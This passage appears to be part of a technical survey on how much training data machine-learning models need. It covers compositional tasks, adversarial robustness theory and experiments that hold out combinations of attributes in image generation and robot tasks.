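Each example supplies 32 output bits, but some are nearly constant and others duplicate each other. Elser and Lal estimated that an example carries only 10.6 bits of information for a circuit of AND and OR operations, and 14.2 bits for a circuit of majority votes. Dividing 1,868 by these figures gives a prediction that 176 examples are enough for the first circuit and 132 for the second.

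The measurements roughly agree with the theory. For both circuits, accuracy on new inputs stayed well below 100 percent with 128 training examples but appeared to be approaching 100 percent with 256. The experiment covered only one circuit of each kind, and the gap between 128 and 256 is too wide to show whether the AND/OR circuit needs more examples than the other. Still, 256 examples are a tiny fraction of the 4.3 billion possible inputs.

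Elser and Lal got this result with an algorithm that searches for parameters that satisfy every example at once and permits only circuits in which each node depends on at most three others. A standard network trained by gradient descent, the usual training method, which reduces error in small steps, showed no such transition with up to 512 examples. Adding a penalty that favours few connections did not help on these circuits. On a simpler task, where each output bit depended on three neighbouring input bits, the same penalty allowed gradient descent to reach 100 percent accuracy with 96 examples.

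A similar count for the random hierarchy model shows that gradient descent can need far more data than the minimum required to identify the rules. With eight classes and three levels, the rules contain about 490 bits once the arbitrary names of the hidden features are removed. A class label carries at most 3 bits, so at least 163 examples are needed to identify the rules exactly. The deep networks needed about 25 times as many to reach an error of 8.75 percent. When the pairs no longer correlate with the class, the rules still take only a few hundred bits to specify, but the networks fail with almost any amount of data.

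### Showing the intermediate steps

If a final answer gives little information about the parts, the training examples can include the steps that lead to it. For parity, the steps could be the running result after each bit. Each step then depends only on the previous result and the next bit, so a table of four entries describes it.

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) analysed the general case in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*. In their model, an unknown rule reads a string of bits and adds one bit to its end. Repeating this T times produces a chain whose last bit is the answer. The learner sees either the whole of each training chain or only its last bit. In both cases it is tested on predicting the last bit for new inputs from the same distribution.

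They assume that the class of possible rules has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs to which the rules can give every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The VC dimension measures the size of an infinite class roughly as the logarithm of the number of rules measures the size of a finite one.

If a learner is given only final answers, the number of examples it needs can grow with the number of steps, T, at almost any rate from zero to linear. If it is given every step, the number does not depend on T, which rules out the logarithmic dependence that earlier work had left open. The upper bound on examples is therefore the same for a thousand-step calculation as for a ten-step calculation that uses the same kind of rule.

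The learner needs fewer examples, but each one is longer, and somebody has to produce a thousand labels for a thousand-step chain. The constant in the bound can also grow exponentially with the VC dimension, although Hanneke and colleagues found much better constants for several common classes, including linear rules. Their result is about what an ideal learner could achieve, so it does not show that a language model trained by gradient descent would do as well. Like other guarantees of average error, it does not ensure accuracy on rare inputs.

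### Bounds for smooth functions in several stages

Similar savings are possible when the inputs are continuous and the task applies one function to the output of another. In *How DNNs Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, Jacot, Choi and Wen (2024) used an example in which a function g compresses 15 inputs to 3 numbers and a function h turns those into 20 outputs. In one experiment, g had eight derivatives and h only two.

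By Stone's formula, halving the average squared error for an arbitrary twice-differentiable function of 15 inputs takes about 27 times as much data. A learner that could train on g and h separately would need about four times as much for g, because g is smooth, and about three times as much for h, which has only three inputs. A network is trained only on the combined result, but Jacot and colleagues proved that deep networks can still learn such tasks at nearly the best possible rate. Their proof assumes that training finds the best possible parameters, which nobody can guarantee in practice. In their experiments, deep networks improved faster with more data than shallow networks and kernel methods did.

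The bound predicts fairly well how fast error falls, and it helps explain why deep networks have an advantage. But its value is roughly ten million times too large, so it is useless for deciding how many examples to collect.

A task may have this structure only approximately. In *Geometric Stability and Sample Complexity for Compositional Function Priors*, Hammond (2026) considers functions that first reduce d inputs to k numbers by a linear map plus a nonlinear correction. If the correction is small, the complexity of the class depends mainly on k and on the k × d entries of the linear map. As the correction grows, a term with d in its exponent dominates. Hammond shows that this term reflects real complexity in the class rather than a loose proof.

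Hammond's bound holds only if the correction has more than d/2 derivatives. For 100 inputs, that means more than 50 derivatives, the kind of smoothness that Favero considered implausible.

The order in which parts combine also matters. *What makes Models Compositional?* (Ram, Klinger and Gray, 2024) measures how strongly a change to one input element can affect the output. Suppose each processing step can at most double the effect of a change. If a network combines 16 elements one after another, a change to the first element passes through 15 steps and can grow by a factor of 2¹⁵ = 32,768. If the network combines neighbouring elements in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, each change passes through only four steps and grows at most 16-fold. The paper's bound on the gap between training and test error is proportional to this factor. It is an upper bound and assumes that the learner already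 knows how the elements group together, so it doesn't show that long chains always need more data.

### Whether images and language have this structure

In all of these results, learners benefit from using structure that the theorists built into the task, and real data might not have that structure. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) notes that nobody knows whether a practical-sized set of elementary transformations could produce all visual stimuli.

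For images, the most direct numerical evidence comes from applying the random hierarchy formula to CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Cagnetta and colleagues assumed three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, and calculated that a network would need about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. This is weak support because they chose plausible values for the number of levels and synonyms without measuring them, and the range is wide enough to fit many other explanations.

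Deep networks outperform kernel methods on real tasks, which is better evidence for a hierarchy of parts because smoothness and low intrinsic dimension cannot explain the advantage. The random hierarchy model reproduces this advantage, because only networks that learn features escape the exponential growth in the training data needed. Earlier studies also found that the deeper layers of image networks respond less to changes irrelevant to the task, such as slight deformations, much as the layers in the artificial task stop responding to exchanged synonyms. These findings fit a hierarchy of parts but don't rule out other kinds of structure.

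A long-standing argument about language holds that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Elser and Lal make the related suggestion that stems, affixes and grammar suit logical rules, but they leave testing on language to future work. Ram and colleagues note that researchers have reported both failures and successes of transformers on benchmarks for combining familiar words and phrases. Researchers have also successfully predicted language models' learning curves from the statistics of text, but this does not settle the matter because the prediction does not depend on any particular hierarchy.

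A task can be mostly compositional and still have exceptions, such as the idiom "red herring", whose meaning nobody could work out from the words "red" and "herring". Suppose a million equally likely combinations follow an additive rule except for 1,000 of them, whose answers follow no pattern. A learner that uses only the additive rule is right 99.9 percent of the time on random inputs, but an attacker who knew the exceptions could choose one every time. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing any particular exception, the learner needs about 3 million random examples, as many as if the task had no structure.

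## Theory of adversarial inputs: how much more data robustness takes

Even when a simple rule gives the right answer almost everywhere, a learner has to estimate it from a limited number of examples, and an attacker can exploit the errors in the estimate. Theorists disagree about how many more examples the learner needs to withstand such attacks. Their answers range from hardly any to many to no finite number being enough, depending on their assumptions about the data, the learner and the attack.

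### Two clouds of points

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a task in which one training example can be enough for ordinary accuracy but not for robustness. Each input has d coordinates and a label, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Inputs labelled +1 are centred on a hidden vector θ, whose coordinates have a typical size of 1, and inputs labelled −1 are centred on −θ. Each coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4). The attacker may change each coordinate by up to r.

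With high probability, a single example is enough to keep ordinary error to at most 1 percent. To keep robust error to at most 1 percent, a number of examples proportional to r²√d is enough when r is at most 1/4. With fewer than about r²√d/log d examples, every algorithm has an expected robust error of nearly 50 percent, about the same as a classifier that gives every input the same answer.

To see where the gap comes from, suppose that d is 1,000,000, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 15.8. The learner estimates θ by multiplying its one example by the label. This estimate is poor, with the wrong sign in about 47 percent of its coordinates. To classify a new input, the learner multiplies each coordinate by the matching coordinate of the estimate, adds the products and takes the sign of the total. For a positive input, the true signal contributes about 1,000,000 to the total. The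 errors in the estimate are unrelated to the noise in the new input, so they mostly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of only about 250,000. The learner is therefore wrong less than 0.01 percent of the time.

An attacker with r = 0.25 can prevent this cancellation by pushing every coordinate against the sign of the learner's estimate. Each push lowers the total by 0.25 times the size of the estimated coordinate, and noise makes that size 12.6 on average. A million pushes lower the total by about 3.2 million, so the attack nearly always succeeds. If the estimate were exact, the same attack would lower the total by only 250,000 and would almost never succeed.

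Averaging n examples divides the noise in the estimate by √n, so the number of examples needed to reduce the noise to a given level is proportional to σ², which is proportional to √d. In this case, the robust error is about 58 percent with 10 examples and 0.8 percent with 15.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no method can do much better than averaging. For the proof, they drew θ at random. After n examples, the learner's best guess of θ is a vector m. As far as the learner can tell, new positive inputs are centred on m and new negative inputs on −m, with the same spread. If no coordinate of m is larger than r, the attacker can subtract m from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The coordinates of m grow with n, and the attack works until n reaches about r²σ²/log d.

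This attack makes the same change to every input in a class, and it works whatever algorithm the learner uses. The bound therefore also applies when there is no attacker but the centres of the two clouds move by up to r between training and use.

The increase is far smaller than the exponential growth in the covering argument. For a colour image of 150,528 numbers, √d is only 388. The constants depend on the model, so this figure is not an estimate for real images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) extends the result to a more general family of Gaussian models. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the bound might not apply to real images if their noise is much smaller or if a learner starts with some information about θ.

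### When rounding removes the gap

Schmidt and colleagues also analysed inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. Each coordinate matches the typical value for its class with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is proportional to d^(−1/4). As before, one example is enough for an ordinary error of 1 percent, but linear classifiers need many more for robustness. If the attacker can change each coordinate by more than 3τ, no linear classifier can have a robust error below one in six.

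A classifier that first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example to reach a robust error of 1 percent. The two tasks are equally easy without an attacker, but the numbers of examples they need for robustness differ by a factor of about √d.

### Experiments on three image datasets

To test whether real images show a similar gap, Schmidt and colleagues used adversarial training, which attacks each training example and trains the network on the altered version. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network correctly classified about 90 percent of test images under attack. On CIFAR-10, the network fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its accuracy on new images was about 87 percent without an attack and 47 percent with one.

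They then trained on subsets of different sizes. On both datasets and on SVHN, a set of street photos of house numbers, models needed significantly more examples to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, enough to show that ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so rounding should help there. Adding a fixed rounding layer greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, as the theory suggests. The experiments did not vary the number of pixels, so they support the existence of a gap but do not test whether it grows with √d.

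Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, and more data does not always reduce this drop. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for Gaussian and binary data models, additional examples can at first widen the gap in error on unaltered inputs between robust and standard models. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that more data can even make a robust model less accurate on unaltered inputs.

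### Replacing labels with unlabelled data

Most of the extra examples do not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved this for the two-cloud task in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, using self-training. The learner trains on a few labelled examples, uses the resulting classifier to label a larger collection, and trains again on both sets.

Many of the guessed labels are wrong. If two thirds are right, the correct labels contribute +2/3 of θ to the average and the wrong ones −1/3, which leaves θ/3. This estimate is shorter than θ but points in the same direction, and only the direction affects a linear classifier's answers. Carmon and colleagues proved that, with enough unlabelled inputs, the number of labels needed for modest ordinary accuracy is also enough for a robust error of 0.1 percent. Their guarantee uses 72 times as many unlabelled inputs as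 the corresponding guarantee for a fully labelled training set uses labelled examples, but both numbers grow with d in the same way. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) gives a similar result, with one labelled example and a number of unlabelled ones proportional to √d.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) explains the result by splitting robust error into ordinary error and a measure of how often an allowed change to the input alters the classifier's answer. Measuring the second part requires no labels.

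Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR-10. Compared with a leading method trained without the extra images, accuracy under their strongest attack rose from 55.4 to 62.5 percent, and ordinary accuracy rose from 84.9 to 89.7 percent. The extra images gave no robustness by themselves, since a network trained with them but without adversarial training in the final step reached 96.4 percent ordinary accuracy and 0 percent under attack.

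The extra images in the SVHN dataset have labels, so the researchers could compare training on them with and without the labels. Accuracy under attack was 75.3 percent with 73,000 labelled images, 86.0 percent after adding 531,000 extra images without their labels, and 86.4 percent after adding the same images with their labels.

Gathering enough suitable inputs remains a problem. On CIFAR-10, the first 100,000 extra images gave about half the benefit of all 500,000. In the two-cloud task, if only half the unlabelled inputs are relevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant inputs as it would if all were relevant, and so four times as many inputs in total.

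### Guarantees for every distribution

Schmidt and colleagues studied particular distributions, whereas a learner in the "probably approximately correct" framework must succeed on every distribution. The number of examples it needs depends on the VC dimension of the class of rules it considers. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) adds an attacker to this framework. It distinguishes proper learners, which must choose a rule from the class, from improper learners, which may return any rule, such as a majority vote among several rules in the class.

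They constructed a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples, even when the class contains a perfectly robust rule. A simplified version has 300 possible inputs, and the correct answer for each is yes. Each rule gets all 300 right but has weak spots near 100 of them, where a small change to the input makes the rule answer no. No two rules share a weak spot. The distribution covers only the 200 inputs on which one particular rule is robust, and the learner sees at most 100 of these.

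Any rule the learner picks has weak spots near 100 inputs. The learner can avoid rules with weak spots near its training inputs, but the training data doesn't show which of the other inputs the distribution uses. On average, at least half of the weak spots are near inputs the distribution uses, so the expected robust error is at least 25 percent. Larger versions of the construction make proper learners fail even when they have more examples, and the full construction combines all the versions into one class.

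An improper learner can solve the simplified version by taking a majority vote among any three rules, because at most one of the three is wrong at any point. Montasser and colleagues proved that improper learners can robustly learn any class with a finite VC dimension, though their bound on the number of examples can grow exponentially with that dimension.

The exponential bound was still the best known when *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) reviewed the subject, but two theorems have since replaced it. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) gives a bound proportional to the VC dimension divided by the tolerated error. Bagging trains many rules on random resamples of the data and combines them by vote. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that the best possible learner needs only a constant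 factor more examples with an attacker than without one. This holds for every kind of allowed change, whether or not the class contains a perfectly robust rule.

This is consistent with the √d gap because the new theorem compares worst cases, and in the worst case, ordinary learning already takes many examples. Linear classifiers through the origin in d dimensions have a VC dimension of d, so learning them under every distribution takes a number of examples proportional to d, with or without an attacker. The two-cloud task is unusually easy without an attacker, and adding one raises the number of examples needed from 1 to about √d, which is still well below d.

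The guarantees also require the learner to know which changes the attacker can make, an assumption that *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* calls unrealistic. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a learner that only has to be right on nearly all allowed changes, rather than every one, can sometimes need no more examples than ordinary learning.

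### A lower bound on model size

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) studied how large a network must be to fit its training data smoothly, meaning with a low maximum rate of change, L, of its output with respect to its input. They proved that if a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples, each with d input dimensions, with training error below the noise level, L must be at least about √(nd/p). Keeping L fixed therefore takes about n × d parameters, although about n are usually enough to fit the examples without smoothness.

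The proof assumes isoperimetry, which means any function that changes slowly takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The probability that one fixed function of this kind fits n random labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². The bound is nearly the best possible, because n(d + 1) parameters are enough to store every training example and build a smooth bump around each one.

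More data makes this requirement harder to meet. With p fixed, fitting four times as many examples doubles the minimum L. The bound doesn't apply if training stops before the network fits the noise.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their formula with earlier experiments on MNIST, a comparison they call highly speculative. With 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the formula gives a minimum of roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10 to 90 percent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 percent at about 3 million. The jump came below the minimum, so the comparison supports the formula only loosely. The experiments also limited the change to each pixel, while the theorem uses straight-line distance. For ImageNet, they estimated a minimum of 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks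 of the time. The theorem concerns the fit to training examples, so a model that meets the size requirement can still be wrong on new inputs.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and proves that L must be at least proportional to n^(1/d), however large the model is. Once n grows faster than exponentially with d, examples with conflicting noisy labels are so close together that no smooth function can fit them. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the original law to models with several outputs and to training examples that depend on one another. *Does Order Matter* (2026) examines how the law relates to robust error on new inputs, a question Bubeck and Sellke had left open.

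### When nearly every input is close to an error

In many high-dimensional distributions, almost every point lies close to any region that has more than a tiny probability. This property is called concentration of measure. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) uses it to show that on such distributions, any classifier that misclassifies a fixed fraction of ordinary inputs is vulnerable to small changes in its inputs. If an input consists of d independent features, changing a number of them proportional to √d is enough to cause an error.

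For example, suppose an input has 10,000 independent coordinates, each with a standard normal distribution, so its typical length is 100. If a classifier is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, at least 99 percent of inputs lie within 4.7 of one it gets wrong, whatever the shape of the region where it fails. To keep robust error below 1 percent against changes of length 10, its ordinary error would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻³⁵. By the formula for finite lists of rules, guaranteeing an error that low would take more than 10³⁴ examples.

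More data can still help if the task has enough structure. In the two-cloud example above, the ordinary error with 15 examples is below 10⁻⁵⁰, because the clouds are far apart and a single linear rule separates them.

A stricter version of the limit applies even to perfect classifiers. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) restates a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, who count an input as vulnerable if a small change alters the classifier's answer. They assume that inputs are spread through a cube without being too concentrated anywhere, and that the class being considered takes up less than half of the cube. As the dimension grows, the share of inputs in that class that are vulnerable or misclassified approaches 100 percent. Under this definition, the new answer may sometimes be correct, because the altered input may really belong to the other class.

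Natural images probably do not meet these conditions. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists, much of the data's probability must lie in regions of very small volume. People still recognise most images that fool networks, which suggests that a robust classifier exists for images. Schmidt and colleagues object to a similar impossibility result because it would also apply to human vision. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimates concentration from samples of real datasets and concludes that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

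### Which failures more data can cure

Computation can also be an obstacle, because the training data may contain enough information to identify a robust classifier that no practical algorithm can find. Carmon and colleagues cite two theoretical studies that point to such barriers. The 2019 proof by Montasser and colleagues also shows that a guarantee about data may not provide a usable method. Their learner first expands the training set into a list of altered inputs. With 1,000 examples and a class whose VC dimension and dual VC dimension (the same measure with rules and inputs exchanged) are both 10, their upper bound on the list's length is about 10²⁸⁷.

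| Cause of failure | Effect of more data |
|---|---|
| Too few examples to estimate the rule precisely | Cures it, and most of the extra data can be unlabelled |
| A learner restricted to rules from an unsuitable class | None in the worst case, though a vote among rules can work |
| A model too small to fit noisy data smoothly | Increases the size needed |
| No practical algorithm for finding a robust classifier | Not a cure by itself |
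| Almost every input close to an error | Helps only if ordinary error becomes extremely small |

Comparing robust accuracy on training and test images helps to tell these causes apart. A network that is too small, or that its training algorithm cannot make robust, should do badly under attack even on its training images. Under attack, the CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues did well on its training images but failed on new ones, which points to too little data. Carmon and colleagues gained about seven points from 500,000 more images, which supports this diagnosis. But their network still misclassified more than a third of test images under attack, and their experiment could not show whether more data would fix the remaining errors.

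## Experiments that hold out combinations of visual and physical attributes

A learner can work out combinations it has never seen if the task has the right structure and the training data contain the right combinations. To test whether ordinary networks do this, experimenters need to know exactly which combinations a network has seen. They rarely know this for photographs collected from the internet, so they generate their own images or robot demonstrations.

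### The held-out grid

These experiments usually start with a list of factors and their values, such as four shapes and eight colours, which give 32 combinations. The experimenter trains a network on some of the combinations and tests it on the rest. Every shape and every colour must appear during training, so that only the combinations are new in the test.

The number of distinct combinations and the number of examples of each can both affect the result, and their effects are easy to confuse. If an experimenter adds combinations and keeps 300 images of each, the training set also grows, so any improvement might come from the extra images. Keeping the total number of images fixed while varying the number of combinations rules out that explanation.

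### Distinct combinations against repeated examples

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng et al., 2026) applied this design to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each model had to generate one object of a given shape and colour. The training sets contained 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images, spread over 8, 16 or 24 of the 32 combinations. At each training set size, models trained on more combinations did better on the held-out ones, even though they had fewer images of each combination. Adding images of the same combinations did not consistently improve results.

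In a related set of runs, each with about 15,000 images, an answer counted as correct only if both shape and colour were right.

| Training combinations (of 32) | Images of each | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 1,900 | 38 percent |
| 16 | about 940 | 90 percent |
| 24 | about 630 | 100 percent |

Each accuracy is an average of three runs. With eight combinations, the standard deviation across runs was as large as the average, so the random start of training can matter as much as the data when few combinations are available. The choice of combinations mattered less. Five random selections of 16 combinations gave 100 percent accuracy four times and 87.5 percent once.

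The number of colours that appeared with each shape in training predicted accuracy better than the share of the grid used in training. Accuracy was around 40 percent with two colours per shape, between 59 and 100 percent with four, and 100 percent in every setting with six or more. Training on a quarter of the grid gave 38 percent accuracy with four shapes and eight colours and 100 percent with eight shapes and 16 colours, though only one run tested the larger grid. The total number of training combinations predicted accuracy almost as well as the number of colours per shape, and twelve settings are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

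The difference would matter a lot for larger grids. If about six partners per value were always enough, a grid of 100 by 100 values would need only about 600 of its 10,000 combinations. Nobody has shown that the number stays at six, and other pairs of factors in the same study needed more. Models that combined size with shape drew the right size only 72 percent of the time on unseen combinations, even after training on three quarters of the combinations.

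More images also did little to help models generate values outside the training range. Models trained on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels could draw slightly larger and smaller ones, but increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not widen the range of sizes they could draw by more than the variation between runs. An out-of-range value for one factor could also reduce accuracy on others. In a model that handled size, position, shape and colour together, asking for a position outside the training range cut shape accuracy from 100 to 32 percent, while colour accuracy stayed at 100 percent.

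### Scenes with several objects

*When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) used larger grids and more complicated scenes. Each grid combined two factors with ten values each. One paired the colour of a sphere with the colour of a cube, another paired the colour of several spheres with how many there were, and a third paired the colour of one sphere with its direction from a second, brown sphere.

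The researchers removed combinations one diagonal at a time. A diagonal contains every value of both factors exactly once, so removing it leaves every value in the data but in one fewer combination. They held out between zero and eight of the ten diagonals and kept the total close to 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 images. With 100,000 images, a full grid has 1,000 images of each combination, and a grid without eight diagonals has 5,000 images of each of the remaining 20 combinations.

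Accuracy on unseen combinations fell in all three tasks as more diagonals were missing, despite the extra repetition. It fell least for pairs of colours and most for spatial relations. The models still drew spatial relations well for combinations they had trained on, so they had learned the directions and the colours but could not reliably recombine them. The counting results are harder to interpret because accuracy was lower and less stable even on familiar combinations.

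The kinds of mistakes also differed. With half the combinations missing, models confused similar colours, such as purple with red or blue, and usually drew one object too many or too few when they miscounted, but their errors in direction were scattered around the circle. The same decline appeared in a more realistic test with pairs of objects such as a dog and a couch, where models often drew only one of the two. Jeong and colleagues note that Uselis, Dittadi and Oh found a similar decline in 2025 in networks that recognise images rather than generate them.

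In both studies, adding distinct combinations mattered more than adding images of the same ones. The studies differ on whether more images help. Larger training sets raised accuracy on unseen combinations in the experiments with several objects, probably because those scenes vary more. A few hundred images may show nearly everything about a single red square on a plain background, but not about two spheres that can appear at many positions and distances.

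### Covering every pair with sixteen tasks

Robot demonstrations cost much more than synthetic images, so the choice of which combinations to collect matters more. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four coloured buttons, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 tasks.

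In one series of runs with a fixed total number of demonstrations, success on unseen tasks rose from under 1 percent with four training tasks to 24 percent with eight and 82 percent with sixteen. Each task contains three pairs of values: object and container, object and button, and container and button. For a given number of training tasks, the robot generally did better on an unseen task if more of that task's pairs had occurred in training. The effect was clearest with twelve or fewer training tasks.

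This suggests choosing tasks that together cover every pair. There are 48 possible pairs and each task contains three, so at least 16 tasks are needed. An orthogonal design reaches this minimum by including every pair exactly once. The following table shows one such design. Each cell gives the button to press after putting that row's object into that column's container.

| | Container A | Container B | Container C | Container D |
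|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1 | red | blue | green | yellow |
| Object 2 | blue | green | yellow | red |
| Object 3 | green | yellow | red | blue |
| Object 4 | yellow | red | blue | green |

Each object is paired with each container in one cell, and each colour occurs once in every row and column. The task "object 1, container A, blue" is missing, but each of its pairs occurs in another task. Object 1 goes into container A before the red button is pressed, object 1 occurs with blue in container B, and container A occurs with blue for object 2.

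After training on an orthogonal set of 16 tasks, the robot succeeded in 78.2 percent of trials on the other 48. A robot trained on all 64 tasks succeeded in 78.6 percent of trials overall. When demonstrations were scarce, training on the 16 tasks gave better results than training on all 64, because the robot saw each task more often. Once the training set covers the pairs that matter, spreading a small number of demonstrations over more combinations can therefore make results worse.

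Sixteen tasks would be too few if pairs of factors could interact freely, because a rule that allows those interactions has 37 free numbers by the earlier count. The design probably worked because the three steps are nearly independent; for example, the object determines where to grasp, regardless of the container or button.

Covering pairs can still help with independent steps, because the network can learn from them which part of the instruction controls which movement. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on only four tasks, in which each object always went with the same container and the same button. The robot performed these four tasks well but succeeded on the other 60 only 0.4 percent of the time. They then trained it briefly on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, which raised that rate to 54.7 percent. Training a new network on the same total number of demonstrations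 worked much less well. The first network had apparently already learned the movements and needed only a few examples to learn when to use them. The 60 tasks were no longer unseen after the brief training, but brief training on the orthogonal set, which leaves most tasks unseen, showed a similar trend.

In a harder task, where one step depended on another, the robot had to put a first object into any container except the one specified for a second object. Wang and colleagues kept the number of training tasks at 12 but reduced the number of different pairings between the first object and the forbidden container from 12 to 4. Success on unseen tasks fell, and the robot put the first object into the forbidden container more often. When two factors jointly determine an action, the training data need to cover their combinations much more fully.

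The evidence from human demonstrations is much weaker. On a task with 27 combinations, a robot trained on nine of them succeeded in 12 percent of trials on those nine and 13 percent on the other 18. It did no worse on the combinations missing from its training, but it failed so often on both sets that we can infer little about how a competent robot would do.

### Missing pairs that cost nothing

In *Neural Modal Decomposition*, Park and Sengupta (2026) trained a network to predict how radio-frequency signals pass through small metal patterns on a chip. Signals enter and leave at ports on the edge, and each training example used two ports. There were 466 usable pairs of ports, and the network handled pairs missing from the training data as well as those it had trained on.

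Park and Sengupta removed every example of 54 pairs, which made up 12.5 percent of the training data, and trained the network again. For comparison, they trained another network after removing 12.5 percent of the examples at random, so that all pairs remained. They repeated the experiment with 82 pairs, or 20.5 percent of the data. The table gives the average error on test examples of the held-out pairs.

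| Share of data removed | Error after removing whole pairs | Error after removing examples at random |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 percent | 0.0302 | 0.0313 |
| 20.5 percent | 0.0329 | 0.0323 |

The small differences go in opposite directions, so holding out whole pairs had no visible effect on error beyond that of having less training data. With the full training set, the error on the same test examples was 0.0295. The network was also no more accurate on the most common quarter of pairs than on the rarest quarter, even though some pairs occurred up to 168 times as often as others.

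This was a mild test, because training still included at least four fifths of the pairs and every port position. Jeong and colleagues, by contrast, held out up to 80 percent of their combinations. Park and Sengupta also gave their network a structure that matches the physics. It computes separately how strongly each port is connected to each resonance of the metal pattern, then multiplies the values for the two ports. What the network learns about a port in one pair therefore applies to every other pair that includes that port.

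### Why the results differ

The results of these experiments differ partly because some factors interact more strongly than others. Colour and shape hardly affect each other in a drawing, but size and shape interacted in the experiments of Sethi and colleagues because they defined the size of every shape by a single radius. At a radius of 12 pixels, a square covers 576 pixels and a triangle only about 250. Two thirds of the size errors came from triangles of this radius that the models drew about 8 percent too large. These errors might have been rarer if the researchers had defined size by area, so results can depend on how the factors are defined.

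Attributes can also interact because of how the objects fit into the scene. Models tested on combinations of shape and number failed at every level of coverage. With three quarters of the combinations in training, they got the shape right in only 10 percent of unseen cases. In 79 percent of the images, neighbouring objects touched and merged into a blob that the scoring program could not match to any shape.

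Accuracy also depends on how the network receives the values. Sethi and colleagues normally gave their models sizes as numbers, so that 12 lies between 11 and 13. In one run, they replaced each number with a pretrained text encoder's output for a sentence stating the size. The model still drew every training size correctly, but its accuracy on sizes between them fell from 97 to 13 percent. Jeong and colleagues gave their models each direction as an unrelated category, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring directions are similar. This might help explain why errors in direction were so scattered, though they did not run a comparable test.

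Building independence into a network saves training data only when the factors are independent. Wang and colleagues tested a robot controller that receives only the part of the instruction relevant to the current step. It did well on unseen button tasks after training on few combinations. But in the task with a forbidden container, the controller's input did not specify which container to avoid when it placed the first object, and no amount of training data could have supplied that information.

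### What a grid cannot show

The factors that make real tasks diverse are hard to define explicitly, as the robotics paper *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel* acknowledges. It describes objects by texture, geometry and size, their placement by six numbers for position and orientation, and the surroundings by brightness, colour temperature, shadow direction, surface material and clutter. The list omits weight, stiffness and slipperiness, any of which could determine whether a grasp works, so a team could cover every pair on the list and still miss the combination that causes a failure.

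The team reports that collecting data by factor improved performance by more than 45 percent with five to ten times fewer demonstrations. This shows that an imperfect list can still be useful. But the method also adds data in several rounds and adjusts the mixture each time, so the gain can't be attributed to distinct combinations alone.

Large pretrained models are difficult to test on held-out combinations because experimenters do not control their training data. Sethi and colleagues tested eight public text-to-image models and found that none followed a requested size better than chance, while the best model drew the right number of objects 58 percent of the time. Experimenters cannot trace these failures to particular combinations missing from the training data. The same difficulty applies to vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Wang and colleagues trained their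 robot controllers from scratch, apart from a pretrained image encoder, and left pretrained vision-language-action models to future work.

Experiments on small grids also provide little evidence about failures that occur only when many factors coincide. The four-factor model of Sethi and colleagues trained on a random three quarters of 3,200 possible combinations and drew the unseen ones perfectly. But for about 98 percent of the unseen combinations, every group of three values would already have occurred together in training. The experiment therefore hardly tested whether the model could handle new triples, let alone a new set of six unusual values. Wang and colleagues expect that longer robot tasks may require training data that covers groups larger than pairs.

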